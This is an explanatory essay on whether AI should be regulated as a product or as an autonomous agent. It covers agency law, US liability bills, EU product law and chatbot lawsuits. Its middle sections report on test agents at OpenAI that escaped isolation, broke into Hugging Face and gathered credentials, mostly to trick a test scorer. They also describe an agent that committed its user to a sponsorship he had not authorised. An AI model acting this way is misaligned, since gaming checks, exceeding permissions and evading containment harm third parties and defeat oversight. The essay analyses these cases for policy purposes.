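# AI as a product or as an autonomous agent: what each view implies for policy

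## What does it mean to treat AI as a product or as an agent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name for computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as writing, translating, programming and planning. Since ChatGPT brought such systems to a mass public in late 2022, governments have argued over what rules they need, and a good deal of that argument comes down to what people take AI to be. Some treat it as a product: companies make it, sell it and use it, and when it does damage somebody along that chain has to answer. Others treat it as an agent, an actor whose own behaviour can be the source of harm and which may one day escape human control and displace people. (Engineers and lawyers also use "agent" for a system that merely carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Without a qualifier, the word here has the stronger sense.)

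People who see AI as a product usually favor liability law, industry-specific rules, and resilience, which is a society's capacity to limit harm, absorb it and recover. People who see it as an agent usually favor nonproliferation (keeping a dangerous capability in few hands), control of the computing power behind AI, and pauses or bans. Neither view leads to these policies on its own.

### Three questions

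People who see AI as a product and people who see it as an agent disagree about where harm comes from, whether anyone can correct a mistake after release, and who is in a position to prevent harm.

The essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* distinguishes two sources of harm: misuse, in which people use AI as a tool in dangerous ways, and misalignment, in which AI takes actions of its own at the expense of human interests. The product view is about misuse and ordinary accidents. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* (2026) argues that AI "needs no ambitions of its own to cause major harm", since an unreliable system with too much access and too little oversight is enough. The agent view is mainly about misalignment.

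The same event can fit both views. In July 2026 it emerged that AI systems being tested at OpenAI had broken out of their test environment and into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's knowledge or approval. A commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) called this an early case of a system that had "gone rogue". A writer for the security site WeLiveSecurity (2026) thought that label inappropriate and blamed people who had failed to control the systems. The two writers disagree about whether a regulator should focus on the systems' behaviour or on the people's failure to control them.

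The stakes of the two views differ most in whether mistakes can be corrected. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, describes a typical product failure. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The failure was serious, but outsiders could measure it and a hospital could switch the tool off. People on the agent side worry about a failure that would remove the ability to switch AI off at all. *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats a global catastrophe from loss of control as a real possibility within the next one to ten years, perhaps followed by "permanent human disempowerment". The Foundation for American Innovation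 points out that in the Hugging Face case, the systems' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, never left OpenAI's machines. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run a model, but because these weights had not left, OpenAI could still shut the systems down.

Narayanan and Kapoor list who could control AI to prevent harm, from most to least centralised: governments, model developers, application developers, deployers and end users. People who hold the product view place more responsibility on those lower in the list. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information showing whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so the useful defences are spam filters, browser protections and trained staff. The case for resilience starts from this reasoning. People who hold the agent view place more responsibility on those higher in the list. If users could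 not restrain the finished system, only governments and the few companies able to build it could prevent harm, and they would have to act before it was built.

### Normal technology and superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the best-known statement of the product view. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which still allows for large effects. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building usable products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations adopt those products. Methods may improve quickly, but benefits and harms arrive only with use. Factory owners, for example, saw little gain from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore forecast that AI's effects will unfold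 over decades. On safety, they describe a causal chain in which rising capability gives AI systems power, and power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will keep rising indefinitely, but propose to keep it from turning into power through limited permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They present all this as the median outcome rather than a certainty. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that their thesis does not depend on AI progress stalling, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough settles whether it is right.

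The opposing view starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a shorter case in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. Miotti writes that, unlike nuclear weapons, which are used only when a human decides to use them, superintelligent systems would be "agents able to pursue their own objectives". Engineers train such systems on data rather than writing them line by line, and cannot explain their inner workings. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, lags far behind AI's capabilities. Even if one laboratory solved alignment, a rival could still go ahead without the solution. Miotti concludes that governments should prohibit the development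 of superintelligence by international agreement.

Much of the dispute is about whether AI can outperform people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it can. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that this is true only because every improvement in the machine gets credited to the human half of the team. Its example is chess, where Garry Kasparov defended human-computer teams until at least 2017, though by the paper's reckoning the human partner had become useless around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated the chess example and attributed it to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. The paper answers that protein structure prediction and theorem proving are not contests of speed. That objection seems right about ability, but it does not settle how much power AI would have, since a system that predicts protein structures better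 than any biologist still has only the access somebody gives it. However, the systems that got into Hugging Face had access that nobody gave them, and *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, denies that control without alignment is enough.

### One release, two officials

A government can set rules that apply before release (*ex ante*) or provide remedies after harm (*ex post*). Licensing is the strict form of *ex ante* regulation, under which nobody may sell or operate a technology without permission. Aviation works partly this way, as a writer in Lawfare notes, since the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies. Liability is the standard remedy after harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think rules before release suit AI badly, because nobody can know the risks until people use the system.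 Someone who fears a failure that can't be corrected sees the same uncertainty as a reason to set rules before release.

Rules that apply before a model is released have to be based on something measurable. One candidate is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make the model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any model had used by then. Training compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, but it is attractive to use because officials can know the figure before anyone has tested the model.

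Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to release it. A product regulator would first ask what people will use it for, since the same model might sort film reviews or draft hospital discharge notes, and those uses call for different rules. The regulator would then ask what the company tested, what it told buyers, whether it can patch or withdraw the model, and who pays if the notes are wrong. An arms-control official would first ask what the model could do if someone misused it or if it acted without human control, and who could get hold of it. The official would also ask where the weights are stored, how much compute was used to train them, and who else could train an equivalent model. If the company plans to publish the weights, the regulator may well be pleased, because that brings competition and lets outside researchers look for faults. The arms-control official would see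 a release that nobody can take back. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) explains that bomb material is rare and needs complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once their weights are out.

Governments can evidently use the arms-control tools associated with the agent view without holding that view. By Miotti's account, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because it could mount cyberattacks. When the company later released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic disabled both. Miotti describes the fear behind these measures as one of "cyberweapons", meaning people using the model to attack computers, and he complains that such measures fall far short of the threat from systems that act for themselves.

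### From a view to a policy

It is tempting to read the policy straight off the view. A course page at Aalborg University does so for Denmark: if AI is normal, the country can lean on adapting the rules it has, and if AI is exceptional, it may need entirely new institutions. As a first approximation this is fine. As an inference it has gaps, and the full form is closer to:

**view + factual premises + values → policy**

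People who share a view of AI can still disagree about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency requirements, safety regulation where markets fall short, and heavy public investment in resilience. A reader who trusts regulators less and markets more could accept their whole account of the technology and still prefer the "permissionless innovation" of the libertarian writer Adam Thierer. Under that approach, as *Radical Optionality* describes it, government would only enforce existing law and help industry regulate itself. The journalist Derek Thompson takes up the normal-technology thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), records him as agreeing about jobs but supporting restrictions on what companies may release. The dangers he cites are cyberattacks and biological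 weapons, so someone can worry chiefly about human misuse of AI and still want tighter regulation.

People who see AI as an agent also disagree about policy. Miotti wants a prohibition. The AI Futures Project, which shares his fears, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether and proposes to delay it until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly opposite reasons. It argues that because AI is so abnormal, the West must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that governments manage both misuse and misalignment poorly, so even someone who firmly believes AI agents are dangerous need not favour state control.

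People who agree on the facts can still disagree about policy because their values differ. Cost-benefit analysis favours a restriction when p × L is greater than C, where C is the restriction's cost to society, L is the loss it would avert, and p is the probability of that loss without it. If p is 1%, the loss has to be more than a hundred times the cost. Two people can agree on that 1% and still disagree about the restriction, because one counts only the people now alive and the other also counts every future generation that extinction would prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this calculation. They argue that there is no record of similar events and no precise model from which to derive p, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They rely instead on the political principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that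 reasonable people can reject. Their 2026 essay therefore sets a higher bar for measures that act on anticipated harm, burden firms that did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. A defender of the agent view can reply that reasonable people may also reject a gamble that AI companies take on their behalf, and measuring AI will not settle that disagreement.

The factual premises are easier to test, but each side tends to leave its own unstated. The product view supports relying on liability only if courts can trace a harm to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this varies. Investigators can usually tie a crash to a faulty vehicle, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms have done to social media users, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble the first case and others the second. Remedies after the fact also assume that the harm is recoverable,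 with a solvent company left to pay and a victim left to compensate. They concede that a company could grow so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it", in which case market penalties for carelessness would be little comfort. They propose preventing such concentration, but that is a separate policy that needs its own defence.

The agent view justifies a ban only if one assumes that a single failure could be irreversible. Otherwise, developers could make AI safe through trial and error, as engineers did with aircraft. Banning development well short of superintelligence also requires assuming that nobody can predict when it will become dangerous. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is based on this second premise. Parties would forgo work that materially advances towards superintelligence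 because it is uncertain when further progress would produce it.

Finally, somebody has to be able to police the inputs. Miotti thinks this is possible because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them, and satellites can spot the data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, that the core techniques are common knowledge, and that adversaries can match the leading models within months. These claims are partly compatible, because chips are a bottleneck for training the next and largest model but much less of one for copying last year's. Miotti also expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware to make monitoring harder, perhaps impossible within a few years. He therefore wants to impose the ban now, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor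 see the same trend as a reason to spend the effort on resilience.

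## Is an AI agent a party to hold to account or a successor to contain?

On 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by "rogue" AI agents. The witnesses included Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a group that wants to delay superintelligence (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Ohm explained how courts could hold companies responsible for their AI agents. Both witnesses were there to discuss the same software, but "agent" means something quite different in liability law than in forecasts of superintelligence.

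In law, an agent acts for somebody else, the principal, and the useful question is who is accountable for what the agent does. An AI system in that position is an accountable agent. A successor is an agent in a stronger sense, a system that could displace people. Suing a successor would be pointless, so the question is whether people can contain it or should build it at all. "AI agent" below is the industry's name for software that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser or a payment account. Such software could be an accountable agent, an early successor or neither.

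### Principals, employees and tools

In law, agency is a relationship between persons in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control. The agent's authorized acts bind the principal. An employer must also pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. For example, the employer is liable if a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on his round, but usually not if the accident happens while he is using the van for a weekend trip, because the trip is not part of his work.

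Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the approach to Davos but not the sponsorship. For cases where a system drifts away from any plan its user could have endorsed, Yao turns to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, and to the frolic rule, which frees employers from liability when employees go off on business of their own. The frolic rule is tolerable for human employees partly because the victim can still sue the employee. If an AI agent goes on a frolic and its user escapes liability, the victim has nobody to sue unless the law makes somebody else liable, such as the developer.

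American law mostly avoids this problem by treating software as a tool. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law, classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that this hurts companies, because they cannot escape liability by arguing that a tool was acting for its own purposes, as they sometimes can with an employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case, the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answers, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. California has since passed a law, AB 316, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy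 as a standalone defence.

A US appeals court reached a similar result in August 2026, in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that shops for its users, and Amazon wanted to keep the assistant off its website. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, which forbids people to access computers without authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the user, not the assistant, "accesses" the site. ZwillGen, a law firm, quotes the judges as saying of the assistant that "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The ruling was limited to this assistant and these facts, and PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* notes that the judges left open whether a more autonomous system could change the outcome.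 In practice, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a person does the accessing, and the hard part is working out which person.

### Identification, duties and personhood

Proposals for agent identification address that difficulty. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would give NIST, the federal standards agency, a year to write standards for identifying AI agents. One sponsor told Axios that companies could then "know exactly who's behind them" (*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) suggests combining agent IDs with logs, so that a court can see when a user lost effective control. The paper sorts AI agents into five levels of autonomy and moves liability from the user towards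 the developer as the level rises. This approach is modelled on British law on self-driving cars, which holds the company behind the software, not the person in the seat, responsible for how the car drives itself.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act takes more from traditional agency law. It would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents and require them to act in the user's best interest, according to Warner's office (2026). FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* lists further duties in the draft. A provider must act prudently, must not use the user's financial accounts for its own benefit, and must not let the system delegate its authority to other AI agents without the user's specific consent. A human agent owes much the same duties, but the draft places them on the company that supplies the software.

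Some legal scholars, including Cullen O'Keefe, want AI agents themselves to follow the law. Under their proposal for "law-following AI", developers would build agents that refuse illegal instructions, as a decent employee would, and the law could give these agents duties without giving them rights. This would help when a user orders a crime, but it is less clear that it would help when an agent itself chooses a crime as a way to finish a lawful task, because training that failed to prevent that choice might also fail to teach the agent to obey the law.

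Legal personhood would go further. A legal person is something that can own property, make contracts and appear in court. It doesn't have to be conscious, since corporations are legal persons. An AI agent with its own assets or insurance could in principle compensate a victim who could not trace its maker. However, it would have only the assets somebody gave it, and a company could use a poorly funded AI person to shield itself from claims by the people it harmed. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out personhood for AI.

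Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that liability law does not need wholesale reform yet. He says today's AI agents resemble ordinary products because the developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through the price. He thinks users should answer for risks they understood and took anyway. He concedes that, as capabilities advance, the law may have to place more weight on the behaviour of the system itself.

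### A law about agents that treats them as products

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in autumn 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill covers operators, who run AI agents, and developers, who make them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their AI agents could hack would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

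Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification, which is an odd thing to attribute to a tool. Hawley told MeriTalk that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", so the recklessness presumably has to be the operator's. For developers, "reason to know" is easier to prove than actual knowledge. A plaintiff need only show that a sensible company would have drawn the conclusion from the facts it had, so a developer gains nothing by declining to look. Neither standard amounts to strict liability, which Ohm urged Congress to adopt for developers. Under strict liability, they would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

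Despite its title, the bill rests on the product view. "At the end of the day, they're a product," Senator Josh Hawley told the hearing, and he said the people who make one recklessly should be responsible for the damage. He said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and he objected to companies that call their products out of control while avoiding responsibility for them. His earlier bill with Senator Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products, according to his office. A supporter of the new bill needs to believe only that AI agents can do damage and that some company or user could have prevented it. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, made the same point at a panel: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

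Someone who fears AI as a successor could also vote for the bill, but would be unlikely to think it enough. Hawley also sponsors a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would create a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Legislators can evidently use different meanings of "agent" for different purposes.

### When there is nobody to sue

Andrea Miotti's case for a ban on superintelligence rests on the claim that a capable enough system could pursue its own aims against the people who made it. The usual argument for that claim is that whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will do better with more access, more computing power and nobody switching it off. It therefore has a reason to seek these things even if it has no malice and its makers never intended it to. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The argument shows at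 most that a system would have a motive. Its success would depend on how much it can do and on who is trying to stop it.

Holding someone to account after the fact would come too late with a successor. A court can order a company to pay damages and withdraw its product, but a successor would by definition be something the company could not withdraw. The threat of having to pay does make companies careful in advance, but only up to the value of the company. A firm worth a trillion dollars has as much to lose from destroying a trillion dollars' worth of other people's property as from destroying everything. Prison for executives, which Murphy emphasises, adds to the threat, but that penalty also has a maximum.

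### The Hugging Face break-in

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It had blocked internet access and communication between AI agents in many of these training runs, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents got round both restrictions and turned an internal server into a message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of that server in early July did not grasp the significance of the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had set up another board.

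In the main test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than it applies to released systems, to find out what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Starting on 11 July, the AI agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

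Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, published under the same title, the most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. The agents had already found a way to cheat, but they anticipated that the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI reports that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

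This finding rests on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. It leaves out the earlier message boards and the continuing break-in on OpenAI's own network. The investigators also inferred motives from the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked, which may not fully explain what drove them. Still, nobody has published better evidence on motive, and it points to something much more like cheating in an exam than a bid for power. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) similarly said the AI agent "wasn't trying to break things".

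Techdirt goes further and claims that the agents did "literally what they were asked to do", which excuses them too easily. One agent noted in its written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Others stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for what they called the swarm. This is close to what the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. But the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and their motives mostly stemmed from the test. The incident is good evidence that a system can break out without grand aims, but it gives little reason to think that any present system has them. One of the investigators was more alarmed, and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we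 get".

### Three rules for one incident

If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI over a defective product, it would typically have had to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the defect caused its loss. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes the first part easier to show, because one of its headings states that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. But product liability mainly covers things that companies sell or distribute, and OpenAI had done neither with its research model. Hugging Face could instead claim negligence, which also covers careless testing. Under either claim, the damages would depend on what Hugging Face happened to lose. If the AI agents had got into a hospital's network and left without doing harm, the hospital could have claimed little or nothing, even though OpenAI's failure would have been the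 same.

An attribution rule would make OpenAI answer for its AI agents' acts. Ohm told the senators to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident. The result, he said, would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But this substitution adds a human who knew what was happening, and the incident had no such person. Under the CFAA, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring that charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, replies that only the first company to suffer such an incident can claim not to have known.

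The Hawley-Murphy bill would make the case against OpenAI much easier to make. The company was testing these models for their ability to hack, so it had every reason to know about that ability. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The observations from late May would count against the company, as would the other warning signs that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports it missed.

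But attribution works only if someone can find the responsible company. In this case OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face. An ID scheme would probably not have revealed the link, because the intruders were using other people's leaked credentials, and a system doing that is unlikely to identify itself. If the attacker had been an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there might have been no company with logs to examine. Even if a responsible party had been identified, a court might struggle to divide responsibility among several parties who had modified the model.

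A containment rule would have applied earliest, in late May by OpenAI's dates, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It would have required OpenAI to keep the AI agents isolated, stop the runs when isolation failed and report the failure. A "kill switch" bill in the House includes part of this. According to Representative Ted Lieu's office, it would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records, including the model's weights. A containment rule would have to cover internal testing, because one that began at release would have missed a model that OpenAI never released.

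Even a well-drafted containment rule would not have guaranteed success, because OpenAI already meant to isolate these systems and they got out through flaws it had not found. Closer supervision has limits too. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that AI agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human supervision, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Eight days passed between the first intrusion on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's alert. The delay was survivable because OpenAI could still shut everything down at that point, but a similar delay might not be survivable with a successor.

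Containment also would not pay for Hugging Face's repairs, which liability is meant to cover. Nor would it help the man with the Davos sponsorship, because his AI agent never escaped. It had his permission to write to people and used that permission badly.

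## How does the law govern AI as a product?

Most countries already have a large body of law for products that sometimes hurt people. Regulators for particular industries approve products or set standards for them before sale, and if a product hurts someone, courts decide whether the maker has to pay. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI needs both, as medicines do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a drug before patients can get it, and lawsuits then reveal dangers the review missed.

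### Before sale

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to give a screening result without a clinician also reading the image. It checks photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The maker tested it on 900 diabetic patients at ten primary-care sites and compared its results with expert readings. It correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than a mild form of the disease, missing about one in eight, and 89.5% of those who did not. FDA officials judged the benefit worth the risk of missed cases and authorised the software for this one disease in adults with diabetes.

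Whether a car needs approval before sale depends on the country. In Europe a public authority has to approve each type of car. In December 2021 Germany's authority approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives by itself in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. A United Nations regulation sets the tests, which check that such a system can keep its lane, brake for obstacles and cope with another car cutting in. When the system hands back control, the driver must get at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts an emergency stop. In the US, cars don't need approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes standards, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them, and the agency can demand a recall if a defect turns up later.

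These regulators had a manageable job because each product did one thing. They could define success, test for it, and ignore everything else the software might do.

### After harm

Take the model that drafts hospital discharge notes. Suppose it leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, the patient's own doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient ends up in intensive care. An American lawyer could frame a claim against the developer in several ways:

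- Negligence: the developer did not take reasonable care, for example because it never tested the model on patients with allergies.
- Design defect: the model worked as designed, but the design was unreasonably dangerous. Usually the lawyer would point to a better one, such as an automatic check against the allergy list.
- Failure to warn: the developer knew, or should have known, that the model dropped allergies, and did not tell the hospital.
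- Manufacturing defect: this hospital's copy differed from what the developer intended. Such claims are rare for software, because every copy is normally the same.

Strict liability, which holds a company responsible for harm even if it was careful, applies mainly to manufacturing defects. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The buyer could hardly prove what went wrong in the factory, and the company could spread the cost over every bottle it sold. In the 1960s American law adopted strict liability for defective products generally. But as more plaintiffs challenged product designs, most courts switched to a "risk-utility" test for those claims, in which a jury decides whether a design's benefits outweigh its dangers. That test is close to negligence, even when the claim is labeled "strict liability, design defect".

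Sharkey's main argument for lawsuits is that they produce information. The US Supreme Court has remarked that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that the manufacturers know more about them. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep testing after release, and what it learns can go back to the regulator. Sharkey thinks this matters most for a new technology, when regulators don't yet know enough to write good rules.

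Fear of lawsuits can also make companies secretive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes an alternative in which companies receive immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and publish information about their practices. This might well reveal more than litigation does, at least about faults that have not yet hurt anyone, but it would leave the patient in intensive care without compensation.

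### Europe changes its rules

The European Union has gone furthest in extending product law to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court judging whether a product was defective can consider how the product continues to learn after release.

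The greater change is in how claimants prove a defect. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. These rules could decide the case of the patient with the allergy, because the developer holds the evidence of how the model came to omit the allergy.

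Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data that they did not use for work. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because it is a company, or the man whose AI agent bought a sponsorship in Davos, because he lost only money. It also does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

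A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. It covered fault-based claims and, according to Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms?*, would have let consumers sue the developers, providers or users of AI. It too would have made proof easier. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims still depend on each member state's law.

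### Chatbots in American courts

American courts first had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. They had traditionally reserved that word for physical objects and excluded services, which involve human judgement. Sharkey would drop the distinction and treat AI as a product because it can cause grave harm on a massive scale. That seems the wrong test, since reckless lending can do the same and mortgages aren't usually considered products in this sense. A better reason is that a developer, like a car maker, fixes a design once and sends identical copies to millions of strangers.

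The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on the company's app, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claim go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for complaints about its design, but not for complaints about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The distinction matters because the company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

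By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman says that users had an AI chatbot alter photographs of her into sexually explicit images. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) points out that she has sued only the chatbot's maker, not the users who made the requests. Her claims include design defect, manufacturing defect and failure to warn. If they succeed, developers will have to design against deliberate misuse by their customers.

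In March 2026 a jury found against Meta on a similar theory, over the design of its platform's algorithms. Social media companies usually rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) explain in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that recent decisions have avoided Section 230 by holding companies liable for harmful design rather than for users' speech. They add that Section 230 is generally thought not to protect generative AI, since the company's own model helps to write the content. AI developers therefore start with less protection than Meta had, although one jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

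Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled norms for judging that.

### Three drafts in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, a September 2025 bill by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would class AI systems as products. Hawley compares them to a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child, according to his office. The comparison is slightly off, because a toy that breaks often has a manufacturing defect, and the bill has no standalone claim for manufacturing defects, as Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) notes. Its four claims are negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict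 liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous.

Under the bill, a plaintiff normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. The bill makes an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs but does not define the phrase, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Courts could also infer a defect from circumstances. A deployer, meaning a business that uses or operates the system, would be liable if it substantially modified or misused the product. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case as long as the developer is available and solvent. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* adds that the bill would apply to harm before its enactment, which may be unfair to companies that could not have known the rule.

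Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 borrows much of this. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) lists financial loss and damage to reputation among the harms the draft would cover. Developers and deployers who both contributed to a harm would face joint and several liability, which means the victim could collect the full damages from either one and leave them to settle their shares. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years.

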